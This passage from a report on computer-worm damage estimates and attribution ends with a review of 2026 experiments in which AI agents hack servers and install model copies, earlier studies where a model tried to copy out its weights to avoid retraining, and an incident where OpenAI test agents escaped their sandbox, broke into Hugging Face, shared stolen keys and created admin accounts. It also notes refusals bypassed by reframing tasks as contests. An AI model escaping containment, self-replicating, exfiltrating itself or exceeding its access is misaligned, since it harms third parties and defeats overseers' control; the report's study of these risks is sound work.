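| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The probabilities without further AI progress look reasonable. NotPetya is the only worm between 2009 and 2025 that might have caused $10 billion in damage, and one in 17 years is about 6% a year. But this rate depends on the same disputed estimates. If NotPetya cost $2.6 billion, no worm reached the threshold in that period.

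The expected damages are harder to accept. Past worms of this kind cost on the order of $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider the experts' estimates, which are at least ten times higher, implausible. The estimates also conflict with the experts' own probabilities. Halstead and Righetti calculate that the 12% probability implies an expected cost of $2.4 billion a year from the first major worm, whereas the experts gave $15 billion for all worms. Smaller or later attacks could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because a few large worms should cause most of the damage.

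Halstead and Righetti describe their results as guides to the order of magnitude. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents couldn't discuss their answers, and their forecasts were about an imaginary study, so nobody will score them. Halstead and Righetti also warn that many questions had no clear way to be resolved.

The survey's median respondents expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in about 2030 or later. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts now look conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model greatly improved AI's ability to develop exploits in 2026. Faster progress might bring the scenario forward, but it doesn't change how much a worm would cost if the scenario came true.

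### Testing three thresholds

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that there is no settled damage threshold for AI. The table tests thresholds of $1 billion (from SB 53), $10 billion (from the survey) and $100 billion (from OpenAI).

| Outbreak | Published or derived estimates | Over $1 billion? | Over $10 billion? | Over $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | $200 to over $53,000 per site | No | No | No |
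| Melissa | Over $80 million to over $1 billion | Depends on the source | Probably no | No |
| SoBig | $500 million to $65 billion | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | No |
| Stuxnet | $2.9 billion, from an untraceable source | Depends on the source | No | No |
| WannaCry | $1 billion to $8 billion, or up to $68 billion if scaled from the NHS | Probably yes | Probably no | No |
| NotPetya | $2.6 billion to $17 billion | Yes | Depends on the source and the year of the dollars | No |

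The Morris worm's damage was clearly below the threshold, even without an estimate of the total. If the worm had infected 6,000 machines, each at a separate site with costs of $53,000, the damage would have been $318 million.

The losses reported by the eight companies are enough to put NotPetya above $1 billion. It might not pass if only the cost of restoring systems counted. Two of the companies, Mondelez and Nuance, reported restoration costs separately, and these made up about 40% of their losses. If the other six were similar, the eight companies spent about $700 million on restoration.

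A judge could easily use the wrong figure for Stuxnet. Johansmeyer's dataset puts its damage at $2.9 billion, but Halstead and Righetti couldn't find the source of that number. They also mention that a former head of the CIA estimated the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion. That is what the attackers spent, including on building mock centrifuges, so it shouldn't count as damage.

The $10 billion threshold is the worst of the three for these cases because it falls in the middle of the estimates for NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues' total is below $10 billion in 2017 dollars and above it in 2026 dollars, so a question that didn't specify which year's dollars to use could resolve either way from that study alone.

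The $100 billion threshold gives a clear no for every outbreak, but only because none came close. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused about that much damage in 2017. Their methods give very different results, though:

- Replacing the computers that such a worm destroyed would cost about $25 billion.
- Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, with tens of millions of infected computers, imply $85 billion to $193 billion.
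- If the whole world lost the same share of GDP as Ukraine, the cost would be about $408 billion.
- If WannaCry had kept doubling for 13 more hours on unpatched machines, with no kill switch, it would have cost $3.9 trillion.

If a worm of that size spread, people would probably argue about whether it had reached the $100 billion threshold, as they now argue about whether NotPetya reached $10 billion. It might be easier to tell with other kinds of attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people. Counting those people would be much easier than adding up the losses.

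### What a rule about damage should specify

A rule should name the source that will settle the question. "According to credible reports" is far too loose, because Johansmeyer's dataset contains 17 worms for which some public source put the damage above $800 million. The source should publish its method and have no product that the estimate would help sell. If the source gives a range, the rule should say which figure to use. Otherwise, Halstead and Righetti's range of $3 billion to $10 billion for NotPetya would not settle whether the damage passed a $5 billion threshold.

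The rule should also set the threshold in a particular year's dollars. The year of the attack is the simplest choice, since the threshold then doesn't change while people wait for an estimate.

Damage thresholds should separate direct from indirect losses. NotPetya's direct losses were $1.8 billion, but most of the $9.1 billion total estimate depends on a statistical comparison that other researchers could reasonably do differently. A question about direct losses is safer, but it should still specify whether lost and delayed sales count, and whether the total covers the whole world or only places outside the intended target.

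The deadline depends on which losses count. All eight of NotPetya's listed victims had disclosed damage by the end of October 2017, four months after the attack. The first version of the study of their customers appeared in 2020, and the journal version in 2023. Eighteen months should usually be enough for companies' own figures, because that period includes at least one annual report. A question about indirect losses should stay open for at least five years, or include a rule for what happens if nobody has published an estimate by then.

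A workable question for NotPetya would have been "Will listed companies report more than $1 billion in combined losses from this worm, including lost sales, by the end of 2018?" A judge could have answered it by adding up a few company reports. Counting only listed companies makes the question clear but leaves out hospitals, governments and small businesses. If a worm did most of its damage there, as WannaCry may have done, the question could resolve as no even if total losses ran to billions of dollars.

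## Allowing for slow or missing attribution

Judges can add up a worm's damage without knowing who released it. NotPetya's eight listed victims had disclosed their losses more than three months before Britain and the United States blamed Russia. But answering a question about the *creators'* control seems to require attribution, meaning the naming of the person, group or state responsible for a piece of malware. In the six best-known cases, the fastest attribution took three days, and one author is still unnamed after about 18 years.

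### How long it took to name the authors

The number of days in each cell runs from the date in the second column.

| Outbreak | First seen | First credible public naming | First official statement or charge | Conviction or admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | 5 November 1988, newspaper report (3 days) | 26 July 1989, US indictment (266 days) | 22 January 1990, jury verdict (446 days) |
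| Conficker | About 20 November 2008 | None established (over 6,500 days) | None established | None |
| Stuxnet | 17 June 2010 | 1 June 2012, newspaper report citing participants (715 days) | 16 April 2011, Iran (303 days) | None |
| Mirai | 1 August 2016 | 18 January 2017, KrebsOnSecurity (170 days) | 12 December 2017, US court papers (498 days) | 8 December 2017, guilty pleas (494 days) |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 14 June 2017, newspaper report of a US intelligence finding (33 days) | 27 October 2017, Britain (168 days) | None |
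| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 1 July 2017, Ukraine (4 days) | 1 July 2017, Ukraine (4 days) | None |

The Conficker case is still unsolved. The working group never identified the worm's author, and although Ukrainian police arrested three people in connection with it in 2011, no court has publicly convicted anyone of writing it. Leaving Conficker out would make attribution look much faster than it is, because the median time to a first credible naming is about 100 days for all six cases but 33 days for the five solved ones.

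A rule should count from the first public report of a worm, because judges can't start counting before anyone has noticed it. Iran made its accusation 663 days after Stuxnet's creators compiled version 1.001, but nobody reported the worm during the first year of that period.

### Shared code and shared servers

Three days after WannaCry appeared, Google researcher Neel Mehta pointed out that a February 2017 version of it shared code with a 2015 program used by the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky called this the most significant clue so far and rejected the idea that somebody had planted it (Fortune, 2017). Vice's *Snippet of WannaCry Ransomware Linked to Suspected North Korean Malware* was more careful, calling the match only "a decent lead" and noting that the similar code was not in the version that had just hit the hospitals.

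Matching code alone is weak evidence of who wrote a program, because criminals copy one another's work. After September 2016, for example, anybody could build a botnet from Paras Jha's code. A match becomes convincing when investigators find other links to the same group, which takes time. Kaspersky recalled on its research site, Securelist, that very few facts had at first tied the Lazarus Group to an earlier theft from Bangladesh's central bank, and that more evidence emerged later.

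American prosecutors eventually assembled such links for WannaCry. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, investigators connected email and social media accounts, aliases, proxy services and internet addresses, some of them North Korean. The group had also spread versions of WannaCry through servers and accounts it used in other attacks. Investigators have to get many of these records from companies, often abroad. Prosecutors filed a complaint against a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, 392 days after the outbreak and made it public 90 days later.

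### How Krebs found Mirai's authors

The journalist Brian Krebs had no power to demand records, so he relied mainly on the authors' mistakes and on people who knew them. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) describes hundreds of hours of work over several months:

- Anna-senpai, the name under which Mirai's author posted, had listed his programming languages on a hacking forum. Jha's profile on LinkedIn had nearly the same list.
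- Jha used the nickname "dreadiscool" on many sites. A man whose company Mirai had attacked reported that code posted under that name looked a lot like Mirai's.
- Anna-senpai published Mirai's code on a domain registered through a company that had handled fewer than three dozen others in three years.
- Ammar Zuberi, a former colleague, told Krebs that he had asked Jha whether the leak was his work, and that Jha "smiled and said yep".

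Plenty of programmers know C, Go and PHP, so the matching lists prove little on their own. The obscure registrar is better evidence. Zuberi said that only five people knew about it, including Jha and his business partner Josiah White, but Zuberi was also one of the five and had a reason to direct suspicion at others. Krebs also had to discard false leads. Someone claiming to expose Anna-senpai had posted an address in Turkey, which Krebs also found in a three-year-old post about White's nickname.

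Jha denied writing Mirai and told Krebs there weren't "enough facts to definitively point the finger at me." He pleaded guilty 323 days later, as did White. Krebs had been right about both men, but he had not named the third creator, Dalton Norman. His investigation, probably the best public detective work in these cases, would not have met a rule that required *all* the creators' names.

The authorities may have known more during those months than they said publicly. Krebs wrote in the comments under his article that the FBI seemed to have been well ahead of him, and that it almost never confirms an investigation before an arrest or a charge. The 498 days in the table measure how long the authorities took to go public, and a judge would have to wait for them to do so.

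### Secret intelligence and public statements

Governments can use intelligence that researchers never see, but they are slow to publish conclusions and slower to publish evidence. The Washington Post reported the National Security Agency's finding on WannaCry in June 2017, according to The Hill's *WH*, but the White House did not publicly attribute the attack until 18 December. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said that a wrong accusation would have been "more a damage to our national security than a boon".

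Britain had been the first to blame North Korea, in October. Its security minister, Ben Wallace, said the government was as sure as possible but that he couldn't discuss the intelligence (Withnall, 2017, *British security minister says North Korea was behind WannaCry hack on NHS*). The American case also relied on classified information, along with the attackers' tools, methods and infrastructure (Kerner, 2017, *U.S. Government Blames North Korea for WannaCry Ransomware Attack*). There was some outside support, since Bossert said in a briefing that Microsoft had also traced the attack to North Korea (quoted in emptywheel, 2017, *The Moneyless Attribution of WannaCry*).

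In the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls it "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group was responsible. In the Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the Centre finds that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. Ministers then judged from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible. A question about the Russian military would therefore depend on the analysts' judgment, while one about the Russian government would depend on the ministers'.

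Ukraine accused Russia's security services four days after NotPetya appeared. Its security service, the SBU, said that data obtained partly from antivirus companies linked the worm to groups behind earlier attacks on Ukrainian power and transport, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack*. Britain blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the worm appeared, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the United States did the same within hours. Australia joined them the next day.

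A judge shouldn't count the three governments' statements, made within two days, as three fully independent confirmations, because the Australian Government (2018) said that it had consulted the other two governments as well as its own agencies. TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) reports that Russia's embassy in London said the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence". The embassy was wrong if it meant that no evidence existed, but Britain's statement contained none that an outsider could check.

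Naming individuals took much longer than naming a state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses six officers of Russian military intelligence, four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. Prosecutors worked on the case for more than two years and announced the indictment 1,210 days after the outbreak.

Confessions settle attribution better than any of this, but police usually have to find a suspect they can question first. Mirai's creators lived in the United States, where police could question them. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reports that Park was believed to be in North Korea, and the six Russians are no likelier to appear in an American court. Both cases remain accusations and may never be proven.

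### Stuxnet under four standards of proof

Suppose that a question asks whether the United States and Israel created Stuxnet.

If the rule requires a researcher's finding, it had not been met in April 2011. Iran Times' *Tehran says it traces Stuxnet back to Texas* reports that many Western experts suspected the two countries because the worm was so intricate, but emphasised that they were speculating and had no proof. Sophistication narrows the list of suspects to rich and capable states but doesn't show which one was responsible.

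Under a rule that accepts press reports from unnamed officials, Stuxnet counts as attributed from 1 June 2012, when Sanger described the programme, citing people who had taken part. The Washington Post had its own report from officials, and Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) listed both reports on 3 June. Two newspapers' reports are better evidence than one, although the papers may have spoken to some of the same people.

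If attribution requires a government statement, the result depends on which government's statement counts. Gholam Reza Jalali, who commanded Iran's civil defence organisation, blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet in April 2011, and DefenceTalk's *US, Israel behind Stuxnet virus* (2011) calls him the first Iranian official to do so. He cited investigations and the reports that the worm sent from infected computers. But the location of a server receiving such reports shows only where somebody rented it. Jalali seems to have been right, though his evidence didn't establish it. Neither accused government has acknowledged the worm, so Stuxnet would still be unattributed under a rule that required an admission.

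If the rule requires a court's verdict, the answer is also no, and will probably remain no. That correctly answers whether anyone has been convicted of making Stuxnet, but few historians would accept it as an answer to who made it. The question's title should therefore make clear which of the two forecasters are being asked.

### What different deadlines would have done

The count below uses an invented question with two parts: "Did this program infect at least 1,000 machines without their owners' permission, and has a government or court named its creator?" The first part is true of all six outbreaks, so the question can resolve as no only because of the attribution requirement. The count therefore treats yes as the correct result.

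| What the rule requires | Correct after one year | Correct after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No attribution | 6 | 6 |
| A credible public naming by anyone | 4 (all but Conficker and Stuxnet) | 5 (all but Conficker) |
| A criminal charge, or one government's accusation | 4 (all but Conficker and Mirai) | 5 (all but Conficker) |
| A criminal charge, or the same accusation from two governments | 3 (Morris, WannaCry, NotPetya) | 4 (adds Mirai) |
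| A conviction or guilty plea | 0 | 2 (Morris, Mirai) |

So a question that closed after a year and required official attribution would have resolved incorrectly in two or three of the six cases. Waiting another year would have corrected only the Mirai case. Requiring a second government to confirm the attribution would exclude Stuxnet, which seems harsh in hindsight, but it would prevent one government from settling the question by accusing an enemy on thin evidence.

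Stuxnet only narrowly meets the two-year limit, because Sanger's article appeared 16 days before the limit expired. Treating Ukraine's early accusation as credible, but not Iran's, is a judgment based on the evidence each government cited. NotPetya would meet a one-year limit even without Ukraine's accusation, because Britain and the United States also made accusations in time.

A judge could also have answered yes for Mirai for the wrong reason, by treating every version of it as one program and mistaking the arrest of someone who used a variant for the official naming of Mirai's author. Antonakakis and colleagues record that on 23 February 2017, well within Mirai's first year, police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack. The suspect, Daniel Kaye, was not one of Mirai's creators. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that a German court convicted him over attacks with a variant.

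Six famous outbreaks are a small and unusual sample. Investigators probably worked harder on these than they would on an ordinary botnet, so the rates for less prominent malware may well be worse.

### Whether a rule can do without names

Without knowing who created a piece of software and what they wanted, a judge can't answer some questions about whether it is beyond its creators' control. For example, infection counts couldn't show whether Stuxnet had spread further than its creators intended.

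Calling software "beyond its creators' control" assumes that it has creators, but not that anyone knows their names. On 28 September 2016, Anna-senpai told Robert Coelho, whose company protected servers for the game Minecraft, that he was attacking one of the largest of those servers for 45 seconds every 20 minutes. KrebsOnSecurity later confirmed with the server's operators that Mirai had been attacking them that week. The match between the chat and the attacks was good evidence that whoever used the name could command the botnet, and it existed 112 days before Krebs published Jha's name. In the same chat, Anna-senpai said that a customer had used rented bots to attack Krebs's website while he was away, and that he blocked further attacks on it when he returned. If he was telling the truth, he had shared command of the bots but could still overrule his customer.

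Rules can therefore define the creators by what they hold. The 90-day cut-off test for Conficker already does this, since it depends only on whether the holder of the signing key, whoever that is, has sent anything new. The test can't show whether a silent author is unable to act or just unwilling, but knowing who the author is wouldn't necessarily show that either. Stuxnet's probable creators have been publicly known since 2012, and people still disagree about what they intended.

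The other option is to ask whether *anyone* can stop the software, which avoids having to identify the creators or determine what they intended. Since an ability can't be observed until someone uses it, the rule should require a demonstration, such as "Has anyone publicly stopped new infections, for at least 30 days, on machines that can reach the internet?" For Conficker, this question would have resolved as no in 2009, even though its author was still unknown.

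This changes the question, because a worm would count as uncontrolled if its author could stop it but chose not to, and as controlled if a stranger had stopped it after its author lost all control. For people whose computers are at risk, that is arguably the more useful classification. Someone who wants to know whether developers lose control of what they build needs the narrower question, and should say in advance how it resolves if nobody has identified the developer by the deadline. Resolving it as no by default would exclude worms whose authors stay hidden, such as Conficker.

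## What has been shown about AI systems that copy themselves

The people who wrote the worms described so far decided in advance how their programs would break into computers. Once administrators had blocked the Morris worm's few ways in, it had no way to find another. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested worms directed by AI agents, which are AI models that can run commands on a computer. The agents spread AI software from machine to machine, always on computers that the researchers had set up. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing also broke into another company's real systems, though apparently none of them copied itself.

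### What gets copied

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into model weights, a harness and a prompt. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. The prompt is the text of the model's instructions. To make a replica, or working copy, on another machine, an agent has to transfer all three and get the model running there.

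The weights are by far the largest part of a copy. One model in the study took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Few computers on the internet could host it. But a copy with its own weights doesn't depend on any company's servers, so the company that trained the model can't switch it off.

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants through their prompts. Such an assistant looks up related old messages before it drafts a reply. If one of those messages contains hidden instructions to copy the instructions into every reply, the assistant does so. The reply puts them in another person's mailbox, and that person's assistant later does the same. This kind of worm copies only text and not the models, so whoever runs the assistants could stop it by filtering out the text.

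Some agents consist of a harness and instructions, which may take up only about 50 kilobytes, and use a model that a company hosts. Such an agent could easily copy itself, but the company could cut off every copy's access to the model.

Early tests of whether a model could copy its own weights to another machine did not require it to break into that machine. Air and colleagues report that in 2025 Pan and colleagues gave a model direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. The same year, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which tests the steps of self-replication separately. They concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but could already do many of the steps.

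### Breaking in and installing a model

Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, tested the break-in and the copying together. They gave each agent a single prompt naming a target server, which ran a web application with one planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, break in, and install a model and its harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model directing the attack | Weights it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs, including refusals |
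|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 132 | 0% |
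| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so its 81% is for installing those of Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download. To copy itself, Opus would first have had to steal its weights from Anthropic, which is probably much harder than anything in the test. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded in a third of the runs where it didn't refuse.

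Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, because people can often get around them. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could overcome the refusals.

Installing the copy was often harder than breaking in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs but installed a working model on it in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, installed one in 29 of 36. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the best rates in the table are probably out of date.

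Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and datasets, instead of transferring them, although nobody had suggested this. A worm therefore doesn't have to carry its weights if it can download them from a website.

In a separate test, the researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and started a replica there, which attacked the third, and so on. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model was running on all four machines and the researchers stopped the experiment. Each target had a different flaw, and no one intervened.

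One successful chain is good evidence that a replica can make further replicas, but it does not establish a success rate. If each step worked a third of the time, as in the first test, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

The hops took 54 minutes on average, not much longer than Code Red's doubling time of about 40 minutes. But the researchers directed each replica to its next target, whereas Code Red had to find its own. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet would probably be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and are easy to break into.

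The targets had no defences, and each stored login details that real web applications rarely expose. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, likened the test environments to soft jelly, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The comparison is fair, but the targets' weakness casts less doubt on the finding about installing copies, which was the harder step for several of the models.

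### A worm on a closed network

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated imitation of a company network to test an AI-driven worm. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices, each with at least one planted weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single attacking machine and left it alone for seven days.

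The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that anyone could download and that was small enough to run on one GPU. The model chose how to attack each machine, so patching one flaw wouldn't have stopped the worm. The worm could also use published descriptions of flaws disclosed after the model was trained. On three extra machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

| Stage | Success rate | Average result after seven days |
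|---|---|---|
| Identifying the weakness | 82% of attempts | 31.3 weaknesses |
| Gaining administrator access | 44% of attempts | 23.1 machines |
| Starting a replica | 88% of machines it had taken over | 20.4 machines |

On average, the worm spread to 61.8% of the network. Guan and colleagues also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but it exploited an average of 23.1 out of 33 machines, which is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited, 23.1 out of 31.3.

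The worm's overall success rate was higher than its success rate per attempt because replicas kept retrying the difficult machines. If each attempt has a 44% chance of working and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 82% of the time.

The worm spread slowly, though, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, so the worm had no steady doubling time like Code Red's.

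The researchers designed the worm to use its victims' hardware. When it takes over a machine with a GPU, it can install a copy of the model, and replicas on weaker machines send their queries to that copy. The attacker pays nothing for this computing power and has no central server that defenders could seize.

But the main runs didn't test this part of the design, because the researchers were short of GPUs and had all the replicas use a shared pool that they supplied. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed the model and started a replica in 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues demonstrated both the spread and the use of captured GPUs, but not in the same experiment, and they acknowledge that a real outbreak could be slower.

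The 88% in the last row also depended on tools that the researchers wrote to do most of the installation, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install the worm by itself.

On several occasions, the worm changed its own code after failing to break in or copy itself, so the researchers couldn't rely on its logs and checked the machines directly. They also enforced the limits on its spread from outside the virtual machines, where it couldn't alter them. Someone who wrote a stop date into a worm like this one couldn't expect it to stay there, as Stuxnet's creators could.

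The test favoured the attacker, because no machine had antivirus software and each could contact all the others. In a plain-language summary, Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say they have never run the worm outside the test network. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, which a criminal would probably add.

### Slow copies on cheap devices

A worm that could run its model on ordinary household devices could spread to far more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether this is possible. A model with nine billion parameters, or weights, could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

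*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model running across 15 Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each. The model had to be split because no single box had enough memory. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, 100 tokens take more than four minutes.

If capturing a device took 300 calls to the model, in line with the hundreds that Guan and colleagues' worm needed, and each call produced 500 tokens, capturing one device would take about four and a half days. A full copy of the model would require 15 devices. Zhou and Freeman suggest that such a worm might double every few days, which would require a faster model or much easier targets than in this example.

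To test the whole cycle, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry out the whole sequence.

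However, GLM-5.2 itself never moved. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that it ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it, and that those devices also had an open port that required no login. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. One of their results suggests that copies could also learn from each other. When models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

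Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the devices needed no login. He is right that this experiment didn't show a small model spreading by itself. Zhou and Freeman agree, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

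The main disagreement is over how soon AI systems will manage the missing steps. Kurtzer's objections don't affect the hardware results, because it is hard to get a model running on an unfamiliar device whether or not the device has a password. But a forecast based on past improvement is much weaker evidence than a demonstration.

### Which steps the researchers supplied

None of the three experiments included every step that a worm would need on the real internet.

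| Step | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | The researchers named each target | The worm searched a closed network | The worm searched a closed network of eight machines |
| Breaking in | One planted flaw per target | At least one planted weakness per machine | Open port with no login |
| Setting up a model on the target | Yes | In a separate test | Yes |
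| Directing the next attack from captured hardware | Yes, in the chain | No, in the main runs | No |
| Getting past active defences | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Air and colleagues' chain comes closest to a self-sufficient worm, because each replica ran on the machine the previous one had captured. Guan and colleagues have the best evidence of spread through a varied network. Combining the most impressive figure from each study, such as the 81% success rate, the 61.8% of the network and the $55 device, would be a mistake because the figures come from different models doing different tasks.

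### Whether models try to copy themselves

These experiments tested whether agents could copy themselves when researchers told them to. They don't show whether a model would do so without being asked.

Air and colleagues summarise earlier work on whether AI models are inclined to copy themselves. In one study, more than half of the models tried to do so when their work came under pressure and they had access to a cluster of computers. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

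Some AI models have tried to copy themselves in situations that researchers arranged to provoke such behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence therefore suggests that some models will try to copy themselves under particular conditions, but it does not show a general tendency to do so.

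A person could start a worm by telling a model to copy itself, even if the model isn't inclined to do so on its own. Several of the models that copied themselves are free to download, and Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for the smaller ones costs $1 to $2 an hour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best documented case of AI agents getting out of a test began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The company had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet, but OpenAI's technical report describes how they got out through an internal server that supplied software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they inferred might have the answers to the exercises.

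OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using the package server as a message board but let the evaluation continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI took the server offline, restricted what agents could do with it, and resumed the tests two days later. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

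Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI linked it to the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible (Willison, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

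OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Another internal alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The attribution was fast, but it depended on OpenAI investigating itself and admitting what it found.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that draws on an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, has data on 1,206 agents with some involvement, but only about 700 of their transcripts show them taking part in the attack. The trade press also used the larger number, as in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI had started these agents itself, as separate runs of its tests, so they were not replicas.

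According to OpenAI's account in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but six days later it found another version still in use.

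In its account of the intrusion, OpenAI describes no agent copying model weights. Other things did spread:

- Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, which process datasets, and gave some of them a program that fetched new orders every five seconds. This resembled a small botnet with AI agents as its operators.
- Agents shared stolen passwords and working methods through the message board, so agents in later tests could use them.
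- On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

The agents had escaped OpenAI's confinement by 8 July at the latest. OpenAI could still stop them because their models ran on its own computers. It would have been in a much worse position if the agents had installed open-weight models on the machines they took over, as the agents in Air and colleagues' tests did.

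The agents were trying to solve the exercises. A Hugging Face engineer who helped write the company's report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). METR found no evidence that any of the agents tried to warn a human. The incident shows that agents will break out of a test to complete a task, which is different from wanting to survive or multiply. But an agent without those aims might still copy itself if a copy would help with its task.

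### Other break-ins by AI agents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models hadn't broken out of their test environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left those environments connected to the internet, while the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention any model copying itself.

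People have also deliberately used agents to attack real targets. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six points. The spies were directing an agent and had not released a worm, so they could presumably have stopped the agent at any time.

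## Which measures carry over to AI systems and which fail

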